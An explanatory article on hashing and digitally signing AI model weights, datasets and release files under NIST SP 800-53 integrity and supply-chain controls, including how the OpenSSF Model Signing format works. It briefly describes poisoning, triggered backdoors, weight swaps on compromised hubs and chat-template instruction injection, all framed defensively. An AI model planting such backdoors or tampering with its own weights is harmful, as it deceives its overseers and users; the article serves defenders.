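# Cryptographic hashing and signing of AI model weights and datasets under NIST integrity and provenance controls

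## Weight files, datasets and the federal controls that cover them

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. Anyone who can change those files can change what the model does, and the change may never show in ordinary use. Cryptographic hashing and digital signing are the standard ways to detect such changes and to link a file to whoever released it. US federal agencies have a further reason to use them, because a federal system must meet security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), before it may operate. Two of these controls are directly relevant to AI files. SI-7 covers detecting unauthorized changes, and SR-4 covers documenting provenance, meaning where a component came from and who has held or changed it.

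### What a model release contains

Weights, the numbers adjusted during training, make up most of a release by size. They are stored in arrays called tensors. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Publishers split files of this size into shards, often a few gigabytes each, and add an index that maps each tensor to its shard. A 140-gigabyte release split into 5-gigabyte shards has 28 shards.

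Several much smaller files accompany the shards:

- The configuration gives the shape of the network (number of layers, width, vocabulary size), which the loading software needs before it can put the weights anywhere.
- The tokenizer holds the table and rules that turn text into the integer codes the network takes as input, and turn its output back into text.
- The chat template is a short script that arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the layout the model saw in training.
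- Many releases add default generation settings, a license and a descriptive "model card", and a few include Python code for an unusual architecture.

These files are small but important for security. Someone who edits the chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A custom Python file runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. Some older weight formats carry a similar risk because they use Python's pickle mechanism, which can execute code on loading; safetensors, a newer format, holds only a header and raw numbers. An integrity check that covers only the shards therefore misses some of the easiest targets.

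Agencies that train or adapt models also hold datasets. If a dataset is a folder of text or image files, the checks used on weights also work on it. Some large image collections, however, contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Checking such a list can confirm that the addresses are unchanged, but not that the web servers still return the same images.

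An openly released model usually passes through several hands on its way to a federal system. The trainer exports the files and uploads them to a hub, a hosting site such as Hugging Face. An integrator, often a contractor, downloads them, perhaps by way of a company mirror, and may compress or fine-tune them before packaging them with serving software. The agency moves the package onto its own network, which for an isolated system can mean carrying a disk across the room. The serving software then reads the shards into memory. Every one of these steps makes a new copy, and with it a new opportunity for a copying error or a deliberate swap. (If the agency instead calls a model that the vendor hosts, it never holds the weights and has to rely on the vendor's own checks.)

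### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice and a federal standard, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of a file containing only the letters "abc" begins ba7816bf. The same bytes always give the same digest, but changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte file changes about half the digest's bits. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of an enormous file match by comparing one line of text.

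There are more possible files than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist. Security depends on how hard they are to find, and cryptographers distinguish two cases:

- *Second-preimage resistance* means that, given one particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

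Collision resistance is harder to achieve than second-preimage resistance. If a hash function has no flaw and its digest has n bits, brute force needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find a second preimage but only about 2ⁿᐟ² to find a collision, because each new file can match any earlier one. For SHA-256 the figures are 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸, both far too many to compute.

An attacker who wants to replace weights that another party has already published needs a second preimage. A dishonest supplier who prepares a clean version for reviewers and a bad one for delivery needs only a collision. Researchers demonstrated collisions for MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, so digests from those functions no longer protect a buyer against a dishonest supplier, although nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either.

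Many publishers put a file's digest on its download page. A user who recomputes the digest can detect a truncated download or a failing disk, but not a file replaced by an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account, because that attacker can replace the digest to match. A bare digest is useful against an attacker only if the user got it by a route the attacker does not control.

Digital signatures reduce the problem to a single value that can stay the same for years. The signer generates a pair of mathematically linked keys and keeps the private key, *sk*, secret while handing out the public key, *pk*. With *H* for the hash function and *m* for the file, signing and checking look like this:

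1. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)) and publishes the signature *s* with the file.
2. A recipient, who holds some file *m′* that may or may not be *m*, computes *H*(*m′*).
3. The recipient runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m′*), *s*), which returns either "accept" or "reject".

The attacker on the hub can still replace the weights, but without *sk* they cannot feasibly produce a signature for the new digest that verifies under *pk*.

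Signing leaves some gaps. If the recipient gets the public key from the same page as the file, an attacker can replace the file, signature and key together, so the key (or some means of vouching for it) has to arrive separately. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. A signature is also no stronger than the hash it relies on, because when two files share a digest, a signature on one is valid for the other. An "accept" result means only that someone with the private key signed this digest, and the signer may never have examined what the file does.

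That last limit matters most for two kinds of attack. Poisoning alters training data or weights so that a model learns or shows behavior an attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase. A publisher can hash and sign a model with a backdoor just like any other model.

### SP 800-53 and the authority to operate

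NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is a catalog of safeguards. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and a White House budget office circular require its use for federal information systems, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. The catalog groups its controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as SI for System and Information Integrity and SR for Supply Chain Risk Management. SI-7, for example, is the seventh control in the integrity family.

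Many controls have enhancements, which add a function to the control or strengthen it. Each enhancement has a number in brackets, so SI-7(6) is the sixth enhancement to SI-7. An organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. According to NIST, a higher number does not mean a stronger or more important enhancement.

Controls also contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters. The catalog's example is AU-4, which requires an organization to allocate enough storage for its audit records to meet "organization-defined audit record retention requirements". Until the organization fills in the retention period, an assessor has nothing definite to test. The organization can write its own value for some blanks but must choose from a fixed list for others. Whether SI-7 covers AI files depends largely on whether the organization wrote "model weights" into that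 control's blanks.

NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog on 27 August 2025 through an online reference tool, in a browser version and as downloadable data. The release revised SI-7(12), which the online version writes as SI-07(12), but did not change the baselines. The PDF of the catalog includes corrections only up to December 2020, so it has the older wording of SI-7(12).

No system implements the whole catalog. NIST's companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B), sets out default selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency first rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. The highest of the three ratings decides the baseline, a rule known as the high water mark. For example, if an agency uses a model to help sort benefit claims and rates the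 system moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability, the whole system takes the high baseline. NIST uses this rule because it considers the three objectives interdependent, so that a failure in one usually affects the others.

The agency tailors its baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls, and it may apply an overlay, a published set of adjustments for one kind of system. Some controls are in no baseline and enter a system's plan only if someone adds them. The baselines also rest on assumptions that fit AI files poorly. According to NIST, they do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, its term for skilled and patient intruders. These attackers are the best placed to replace a weight file and its digest together. NIST says agencies that face either threat will probably need further controls.

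Military and intelligence systems often follow a different route. FISMA's requirements do not extend to national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence work, command of military forces, weapons and classified information, among other things. For these the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues its own instruction, number 1253, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). It adopts the SP 800-53 controls and takes precedence wherever it differs from NIST's documents. Three differences matter here:

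- The instruction drops the high water mark and keeps the three ratings separate. If the claims-sorting system were a national security system, it would take integrity controls at the high level and availability controls at the low one.
- It fixes some parameter values for all national security systems, which leaves fewer blanks for the system's owner.
- Its baselines assume that insiders are a threat and that advanced intruders may already be inside the network. CNSS describes the resulting protection as a minimum and not a complete answer to either.

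Selecting controls is one of seven steps in the Risk Management Framework: Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor. The ratings above belong to Categorize, and baselines and tailoring belong to Select. The system's owner then puts the controls in place, and assessors test whether they work. At the Authorize step, a senior official called the authorizing official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If so, the official grants an authority to operate, which the system must have before it goes live. NIST's catalog covers this decision in control CA-6, Authorization. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, which matters for AI systems because an integrator may replace the weights many times after the original approval.

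### Two meanings of "SI"

The "SI" in SI-7 stands for System and Information Integrity. Since autumn 2026, federal agencies have also used "SI" for "super intelligence", their replacement for "AI". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies need not alter regulations, contracts or other documents they have already issued, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI by the existing statutory definition of AI, and that the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one.

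Both senses of "SI" now appear in NIST's work on AI security. On 20 October 2026 NIST gave its project on SP 800-53 overlays for AI a new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project page lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as examples of "SI system components". An overlay for SI (super intelligence) systems can thus include SI (system and information integrity) controls. The project's drafts from 2025 and January 2026 still use "AI", so a search for either abbreviation will miss part of the material. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in industry standards and state laws.

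"SI" followed by a hyphen and a number, as in SI-7 or SI-07(12), is always a control. "SI" before a word such as "systems", "agents" or "developers" almost always means AI. A phrase like "SI controls" could mean either, so it helps to spell it out in a security plan or contract.

### Four separate questions

People often call a model file "verified" without saying what the check established. The word can refer to any of four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

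*Is the file unchanged?* A matching digest settles this, if the digest used for comparison is itself trustworthy. This is the question behind SI-7.

A valid signature shows which key produced it. Linking that key to a person or organization requires additional evidence, such as a certificate or a key that the recipient obtained in advance.

A signature looks the same whether the signer trained the model or downloaded it from an unknown source. SR-4 concerns the records that show where the model came from.

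A hash or signature cannot show that a model is safe. If a careful laboratory trains a model on web data that an attacker has poisoned, documents every step and signs the result, an agency that downloads the model will find the digest correct, the signature valid and the records complete, but the model can still have a backdoor. Many unsigned, undocumented models are harmless, though an agency would have a hard time showing that to an authorizing official.

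## What SI-7 requires when the protected file is a set of weights

SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity, covers whether a file has been changed. It has two parts, each with a blank for the organization to fill in. Part (a) requires the organization to use integrity verification tools "to detect unauthorized changes" to the software, firmware and information it lists. Part (b) requires it to take the actions it has specified when the tools find such a change. Part (b) is new in Revision 5, according to *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, Open Security Architecture's annotated online copy of the control. Under the older text, an organization could comply without acting on the changes it detected.

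### Naming weights in the first blank

Suppose two agencies run the same language model. In the first blank of SI-7, which lists what must be checked for unauthorized changes, one agency writes "operating system files and application executables". The other writes the same and adds "every file in the deployed model's release directory". Both have a complete SI-7 entry in their security plans, but only the second has committed to detecting a replaced weight shard. At the first agency, an intruder could replace all the weights without changing any listed file.

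In its discussion of SI-7, NIST lists examples of software (operating systems, middleware and applications), firmware (start-up interfaces such as BIOS) and information (personal data and security metadata). Weights are not listed under any of these. Since these are only examples, an owner may add weights, but the control's text does not require it.

FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, and the Defense Department often set parameter values for system owners, but both have left these blanks open. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* assigns no value to either one. Neither do the Defense Department's cloud impact levels 4 to 6, which run from controlled unclassified information up to secret, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, a third-party copy of the catalog. Some agencies do set values for all their systems.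 For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Information Integrity (SI) Standard* (2025) has an appendix of control parameters. An owner who inherits values like these should check whether they cover model files, because a list drawn up for ordinary office software may not.

The entry should name the whole release directory, because "model weights" would leave out small files such as the chat template.

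### What counts as unauthorized

A hash comparison detects any change, approved or not. This is a problem in practice because even a short round of fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight and so change the digest of every shard.

Approval therefore has to come from a record kept outside the file. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. The team that wants to retrain requests approval through the agency's change process, which SP 800-53 covers under CM-3, Configuration Change Control.
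2. After testing, someone other than the person who trained the model computes the digests of the new files and adds them to a list of approved digests, with the number of the change request.
3. The checking tool compares every deployed file with the list and treats any file that is not on it as an unauthorized change.
4. When the agency retires a version, it removes that version's digests from the list.

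Step 4 is easy to forget, but if the old digests stay on the list, an attacker can reinstall a retired version with a known weakness and the check will pass. Also, if the training pipeline can write to both the model directory and the list, anyone who takes over the pipeline can change the weights and add the new digest to the list.

NIST's discussion of unauthorized changes includes errors as well as malicious activity, so a failing disk that corrupts the weights counts, and so does an engineer copying last month's weights to the wrong server. But a model retrained on poisoned data is an authorized file if the team followed every step above.

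A few systems keep learning while in use, so their weights change by design between checks and no fixed digest can keep matching them. The owner can freeze the main weights, store the learned adjustments in a separate file and approve a new version of that file at set intervals, though this gives up some of the benefit of continuous learning.

### The enhancements and their baselines

SI-7 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so a low-impact system can run a model with no SI-7 check unless its owner adds one. The table lists the SI-7 enhancements most relevant to weights, with the baselines that Open Security Architecture's copy marks for each. It also includes CM-14, which belongs to the configuration management family.

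| Control | Applies to | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Software, firmware and information | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(1) Integrity Checks | Software, firmware and information | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(2) Automated Notifications | Discrepancies found by the checks | High |
| SI-7(5) Automated Response | Integrity violations | High |
| SI-7(6) Cryptographic Protection | Software, firmware and information | None |
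| SI-7(7) Detection and Response | Security-relevant changes to the system | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(8) Auditing Capability | Potential integrity violations | None |
| SI-7(12) Integrity Verification | Software | None |
| SI-7(15) Code Authentication | Software and firmware | High |
| SI-7(17) Runtime Self-protection | Applications | None |
| CM-14 Signed Components | Software and firmware | None |

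FedRAMP follows the same pattern for cloud services. Its Class C includes SI-7, SI-7(1) and SI-7(7), and its Class D adds SI-7(2), SI-7(5) and SI-7(15). None of these sets includes SI-7(6), the enhancement that requires cryptography for every kind of file.

**SI-7(1)** requires the owner to list the files again and choose when to check them: at startup, at particular events or changes of state, at a regular frequency, or any combination of these. Checking only at startup is risky for a model server, because many servers can load a new model without restarting. Adding "whenever the serving software loads a model" as an event closes this gap. NIST's examples of events include the discovery of a new threat, so news that someone had broken into a vendor's hub account would be a good reason to check again.

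**SI-7(2)** requires automated tools to notify designated people of a discrepancy. NIST's suggestions include system owners, administrators, integrators and privacy officers. For a model, the list should also include whoever maintains the weights, because a security officer who sees a mismatch on one shard cannot easily tell whether someone forgot to get a change approved or an attacker altered the file.

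**SI-7(5)** requires an automatic response, and the owner can choose to shut the system down, restart it or apply other controls. Restarting is a poor choice for weights, since the server will probably load the same altered file again. Shutting down protects users from an altered model, but it also lets anyone who can corrupt one byte stop the service. The owner can instead specify a control that restores an approved copy from read-only storage.

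**SI-7(7)** requires the agency to handle detected unauthorized changes through its incident response process. NIST's examples are changes to configuration settings and system privileges, so the owner has to list a weight mismatch explicitly. NIST also calls for a record of these events, partly for possible legal action. For a model, this means saving the altered file before restoring the good one, because the altered weights may be the only evidence of what the attacker wanted the model to do.

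**SI-7(8)** requires the system to be able to audit a suspected violation and start a response, such as writing an audit record or alerting the current user. The record should include the file's path, the expected digest and the digest found. Alerting users is more useful for models than for most software, because users may already have acted on the model's answers.

**SI-7(17)** covers the period after the weights are loaded, which a file check does not cover. It requires controls that let an application protect itself while running. NIST describes tools that monitor a program's inputs and block attempts to exploit its flaws. Such tools could stop an attacker from taking over the serving program and editing the weights in memory. They do not normally compare those weights with an approved copy, so an owner who wants that comparison has to specify it in the control's blank for organization-defined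 controls.

The remaining enhancements matter less here. SI-7(3) covers central management of the checking tools, and SI-7(16) limits how long a process may run unsupervised. SI-7(9) and SI-7(10) protect the boot process and boot firmware, which helps indirectly because an intruder who controls the operating system can make a checking tool report a false match. NIST has withdrawn enhancements 4, 11, 13 and 14 and moved their content to other controls.

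### Are weights software or information?

Of the controls in the table, SI-7(6) applies to software, firmware and information, while SI-7(12), SI-7(15) and CM-14 apply only to software, or to software and firmware. Whether weights count as software therefore affects whether an agency must check a signature on them or can rely on a checksum.

The base control permits weak checksums. NIST's discussion lists parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) alongside cryptographic hashes. CRCs catch accidental errors but offer no protection against deliberate changes. An attacker can alter a weight file and then restore its original CRC-32 value by adjusting four more bytes. A moderate-impact system can therefore meet its SI-7 baseline with a check that a competent attacker can defeat.

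The stronger controls differ in what they demand:

- SI-7(6) requires cryptographic mechanisms to detect unauthorized changes. NIST's discussion mentions digital signatures and signed hashes, and also protecting the secrecy of the key used to generate a hash. A plain SHA-256 digest arguably satisfies the requirement, because it is a cryptographic mechanism and the discussion only gives examples. An assessor who relies on the discussion will probably expect a signature.
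- SI-7(12) requires the organization to verify the integrity of software before it runs, by any suitable method.
- SI-7(15) requires cryptographic authentication before installation. According to NIST, this includes checking that a component carries a digital signature made with a certificate the organization recognizes and approves. A plain digest does not identify anyone, so it is hard to see how it could meet this requirement.
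- CM-14 requires the organization to block installation unless it has verified a signature made with an approved certificate. Here the signature is part of the requirement itself.

NIST revised SI-7(12) in Release 5.2.0, which NIST (2025) issued to improve the security of software updates and patches, following an executive order on cybersecurity. The older version covered only "user-installed" software, which arguably left out a model that administrators had installed. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(12) Integrity Verification*, the new version covers any software the organization names, and its discussion now advises organizations to consider whether software comes from an authorized source. FedRAMP's page lists 5.2.0 as its catalog version but still has the "user-installed" wording, so an owner drafting a plan should copy the text from NIST's online tool.

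#### The case for "information"

Weights fit the catalog's definition of information, which covers any representation of knowledge in any form, including numerical. A safetensors file, like a price table, cannot run and must be read by a separate program. Other government texts also separate weights from software. Congress defined the AI covered by a planned defense security framework to include source code, model weights, and the data and software used for development, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. The National Security Agency and its foreign partners treat data, models and software as separate parts of the AI supply chain, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. These two texts are fairly weak evidence because neither interprets SI-7.

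Treating weights as software also brings them under other controls. SI-2, the flaw remediation control, requires organizations to install security-relevant software updates within a set period. SI-2(6), an optional enhancement, requires them to remove old versions of software they specify after installing an update, but an agency may want to keep an old model to explain a decision it made last year.

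#### The case for "software"

The catalog's glossary defines software as computer programs and associated data "that may be dynamically written or modified during execution". Weights are data associated with the serving program, and the program cannot do its job without them. (Read broadly, though, this would turn many ordinary databases into software.)

The purpose of the controls is a better argument for treating weights as software. SI-7(15) is meant to keep malicious behavior out of a system at installation. Replacing a model's weights can change what the system does as thoroughly as replacing a program, and NIST does not present its list of software as complete. The NSA guidance also warns of malware embedded in weights, according to TechInformed. Pickle-based weight files can execute code when loaded, and any Python files in a release are software by any definition.

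#### What follows for signatures

NIST's discussion of SI-7(5) lists software as one type of information. Under that usage, weights are information, but whether they are also software is an open question.

Whether weights count as software or information changes what the SP 800-53B baselines require only for high-impact systems. At moderate impact, no SI-7 requirement in the baseline is limited to software, so a checksum is enough either way. At high impact, SI-7(15) can require a signature on weights if they are software, though the owner chooses which components it covers and can leave weights out. If weights are only information, the high baseline adds notifications and automatic responses, but a checksum is still enough.

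SC-28(1), which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires cryptographic mechanisms to prevent the disclosure or modification of stored information that the owner lists. Agencies often meet it with disk encryption, which does nothing about weights that someone altered before the agency saved them.

The text alone seems to favor treating a numbers-only weight file as information rather than software. The purpose of SI-7(15) favors the opposite reading, so two careful assessors could disagree. An owner can avoid the dispute by adding SI-7(6), which covers weights under either reading, and by naming the model's files in the blank for SI-7(15). An assessor is unlikely to object to extra signature checks.

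### A worked example

Suppose an agency buys an image classifier that looks for cracks in photographs of dams. The vendor supplies a container image (a package holding the serving software) and a release directory with four files: a 344-megabyte weight file, the network configuration, the settings for resizing images, and a list that matches each output number to a label. Swapping "crack" and "no crack" in the label list would reverse every result without changing any weights.

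The table shows one reasonable way to fill in the blanks, with example values that a system owner would adjust to the system's risks.

| Blank | Moderate-impact system | High-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7(a), items to protect | Operating system files; the container image; every file in the release directory; the list of approved digests | Same |
| SI-7(b), actions | Refuse to load the file, save a copy as evidence, restore the last approved version, open an incident ticket | Same |
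| SI-7(1), items to check | Same as SI-7(a) | Same as SI-7(a) |
| SI-7(1), times | At startup, whenever the serving software loads a model, when a new version arrives, and weekly | Same, but daily instead of weekly |
| SI-7(7), changes to handle as incidents | Any digest mismatch; any edit to the approved list without a change request | Same, plus any failed signature check |
| SI-7(2), people to notify | Not in the baseline | System owner, security officer, administrator on duty, engineer responsible for the model |
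| SI-7(5), automatic response | Not in the baseline | Stop the classifier, restore the approved version, send new photographs to human inspectors |
| SI-7(15), components to authenticate | Not in the baseline | The container image; the release directory, as one signed package |
| SI-7(6) | Added by tailoring; has no blank | Added by tailoring; has no blank |

NIST (2026) assumes the moderate baseline as the starting point in a discussion draft of its overlay for predictive AI, which includes classifiers. NIST does not require organizations to use its AI overlays.

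In this example, the agency signs the list of approved digests to satisfy SI-7(6) and keeps the signing key away from the people who administer the model server. The plan also needs to define "installation", since nobody runs an installer for a weight file. It could define the term as copying files into the release directory.

If an administrator swaps the two labels by mistake, both systems will detect the mismatch the next time the serving software loads the model. The high-impact system will also automatically stop the classifier, restore the old list and send photographs to inspectors.

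The results differ more if an intruder takes over the vendor's download site, replaces the weights with a version that misses certain cracks and posts matching digests. On the high-impact system, SI-7(15) requires the agency to check the vendor's signature before installing anything. The intruder does not have the vendor's signing key, so the check fails and the old version stays in place. On the moderate-impact system, an administrator who takes the new digests from the same site will find that they match the weights, approve the update and add the digests to the list.

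Adding SI-7(6) does not necessarily prevent this, because the enhancement does not specify who must sign. If the agency signs its list of digests after downloading the intruder's file, the check will protect the bad weights from further changes. To stop the attack, the moderate-impact agency has to verify the vendor's signature on the release, or at least obtain the digests by a separate route, such as a document delivered under the contract.

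The agency still has to judge the model itself, even if the vendor's signature is valid. MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a guide that matches SP 800-53 controls to threats against AI systems, warns that most organizations will acquire large language models with little or no way to determine the risk of running them. The dam agency is in a somewhat better position because it can test the classifier on its own photographs before approving it.

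## How a model signature is built from file hashes

In the high-impact version of the dam example, the agency must check the vendor's signature on the release directory before installing anything. Many signing tools handle one file at a time, but a model release can contain dozens. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format covers a whole directory with one signature. The signature is detached, meaning the signer saves it in its own file, usually named `model.sig`, and leaves the model's files unchanged.

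The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed OMS with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The project released version 1.0 of its reference library, `model-signing`, in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the format that June. The latest version on the library's package page is Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October 2025. The developers still label the package "alpha" there, although they called version 1.0 their first stable release, so an agency may have to explain the label to an assessor.

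Sigstore is the open-source signing project that maintains the library. The name also refers to a file format, the Sigstore bundle, and to a service that ties signatures to login identities. Every OMS signature uses the bundle format, even if the signer used its own private key and never contacted the service.

### From directory to signature

The library builds a signature in seven steps:

1. It goes through the release directory, including subdirectories, and finds every file that is not on its ignore list.
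2. It computes a digest of each file.
3. It sorts the files by path and writes an entry for each one, giving its name, hash algorithm and digest. This list is the manifest.
4. It joins the digests in order and hashes the result. The outcome is the root digest, a single value for the whole set.
5. It places the manifest and the root digest in an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about files.
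6. It wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope and signs it.
7. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, along with what a recipient needs to check the signature, and saves the bundle as `model.sig`.

The signer has some choices in steps 1 and 2. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation lists three hash algorithms: SHA-256 (the default), BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. Federal agencies should keep the default because NIST has not approved either BLAKE function. The root digest uses SHA-256 whichever algorithm the signer picks for the files.

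The signer can also hash large files in 1-gigabyte pieces, so that a computer can work on several at once. The library calls these pieces shards, but they are unrelated to the shards into which a publisher splits the weights. A 140-gigabyte model in 28 files of 5 gigabytes each has 28 weight entries in its manifest by default, and 140 if the signer hashes in pieces. The library skips this option with BLAKE3, which already works in parallel.

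By default, the library ignores the Git-related paths `.git/`, `.github/`, `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`. The signer can add other paths, and ignoring a directory also ignores everything inside it. The signature file, `model.sig`, must also be ignored because it cannot contain its own digest.

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to a file stored elsewhere. If the library finds one, it stops with an error unless the user has allowed links (`--allow_symlinks` on the command line). Links are common in models from Hugging Face, whose download tool keeps the real files in one folder and fills another with links to them. Allowing links is reasonable for these models, but the user should check where they lead. For example, if a link leads to a shared disk, anyone who can write to that disk can change the model without touching the release directory.

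### A toy release

An example release has two weight shards, a configuration file and a tokenizer. Each file contains a single letter with no line break after it, so readers can reproduce the digests with any SHA-256 tool. The table gives the first eight characters of each digest.

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | c | 2e7d2c03 |
| `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` | a | ca978112 |
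| `model-00002-of-00002.safetensors` | b | 3e23e816 |
| `tokenizer.json` | d | 18ac3e73 |

The directory also contains a `README.md` that the publisher edits often and has put on the ignore list.

A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so the four digests joined together make 128 bytes. Writing *d*₁ to *d*₄ for the digests in the table's order and ‖ for joining, the root digest is

*R* = *H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ *d*₃ ‖ *d*₄).

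Mihai Maruseac, who chairs the project, wrote in an early change to the library's code that a hash of all the hashes identifies the model and the verifier checks the individual hashes. The file names are not part of *R*.

### The three containers

An OMS signature has three layers. The innermost is the in-toto statement, which comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people make software. Shortened, the statement for the toy release looks like this:

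```
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "toy-model", "digest": { "sha256": "<R>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [ "README.md", "model.sig", ... ]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "2e7d2c03..." },
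      { "name": "model-00001-of-00002.safetensors",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "ca978112..." },
      ...
    ]
  }
}
```

The four outer fields are common to all in-toto statements. `subject` identifies the thing the statement is about, `predicate` holds the claim, and `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim. OMS defines its own predicate type, in which `resources` is the manifest and `serialization` records how the signer hashed the files, so that the recipient can hash them the same way.

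On its package page, Sigstore describes the subjects as a list of file paths and digests, which was the layout in some earlier experiments. Anyone decoding a current signature should expect a single subject containing the root digest, with the files listed under `resources`.

The middle layer is a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). It has a `payload` field with the statement, a `payloadType` field, and a `signatures` list in which each signature has a `sig` value and may have a `keyid`. The payload is in Base64, which represents any data as plain text characters. Anyone can decode it and read the manifest without a key, because Base64 is not encryption.

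The signer builds a string from a version label, the length and name of the payload type, and the length and content of the payload, then signs that string. An example in *Prepare Evidence*, documentation from the software company JFrog, begins "DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 394", where 28 is the number of characters in the type name and 394 is the number in the statement that follows. If the signature covered only the content, an attacker might be able to pass the same signed bytes to another program as a different kind of document.

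The outer layer is the Sigstore bundle, a JSON file. Its `dsseEnvelope` field holds the envelope, and its `verificationMaterial` field holds what the recipient needs to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a walkthrough of the library, this material is a public key or a chain of certificates for ordinary signing. For signing through the Sigstore service, it is a certificate and details of an entry in a public log.

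### Checking the signature

Verification goes through the layers in reverse order:

1. The library opens `model.sig` and checks the signature on the envelope, using the key or identity that the recipient has specified. If the check fails, it stops.
2. It decodes the statement, recomputes the root digest from the entries in `resources`, and compares the result with the digest in `subject`.
3. It reads the `serialization` settings and hashes the files in the recipient's copy of the directory in the same way.
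4. It compares the new list with the signed one. Every name and every digest must match, and neither list may have an entry that the other lacks.

The recipient has to choose the key or identity in step 1. Sigstore's library overview, *model_signing*, explains that signing and hashing have default settings but verification does not, because no default would be sensible. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) puts this choice even earlier and says a recipient should decide whether to trust the signer's identity before validating the signature.

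The first two steps read only `model.sig`, so they authenticate the manifest but don't check the files on the recipient's disk. A general-purpose tool that only checks the signature on a bundle would report success even if the weights were missing. Steps 3 and 4 detect unauthorized changes in the sense of SI-7.

In Red Hat's walkthrough, the user signs a copy of an IBM language model, deletes its `config.json` and runs the check again. The tool returns "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the cryptographic signature was still valid and the check failed at step 4. Knowing which step failed helps whoever handles the incident, since a failure in step 1 casts doubt on the signer or the signature file, while a failure in step 4 points to the model's own files. The developers added more informative errors in version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

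The release notes also describe a serious bug in version 1.0. When verification failed, the command-line tool could also print that verification had passed and exit with a success code. A deployment script that checked only the exit code would have installed the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this, so agencies should check which version their scripts use. They should also test each script on a deliberately altered model.

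Verification can fail even when no one has tampered with the model. Many publishers keep large files in Git LFS, an extension that stores them outside the main repository and leaves a short text file in place of each one. If a user copies the repository without fetching the real files, the check fails on every weight shard. IBM tells users verifying its Granite models to fetch these files first and to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything.

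### What happens when something changes

The next table shows the result of five changes to the toy release, each made to a fresh copy. It assumes the default settings.

| Change | Effect on the list | Root digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter in the first weight shard changes from a to e | The digest ca978112 becomes 3f79bb7b | Changes | Fail |
| `tokenizer.json` becomes `vocab.json` | One name changes; all digests stay the same | Same | Fail |
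| Someone adds `chat_template.jinja` | A fifth entry appears | Changes | Fail |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | One entry disappears | Changes | Fail |
| Someone rewrites `README.md` | None | Same | Pass |

The letters a and e differ by one bit in the usual text encoding, so the first row shows about the smallest possible change to a file.

In the second row, renaming `tokenizer.json` to `vocab.json` leaves the root digest unchanged, because both names come last in alphabetical order and the file digests stay in the same order. The check fails only because the library also compares the names in `resources`. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subjects of a statement purely by digest, so a tool that supports in-toto but not OMS would accept the renamed file if it compared only the root digest. Renaming can affect behavior, because a program that does not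 find a file under the expected name may fall back on a default.

An agency that wants one short value for its list of approved digests can record the SHA-256 digest of `model.sig` and then run the full check against that file. It should not rely on the root digest alone, which, unlike the digest of `model.sig`, does not cover the file names.

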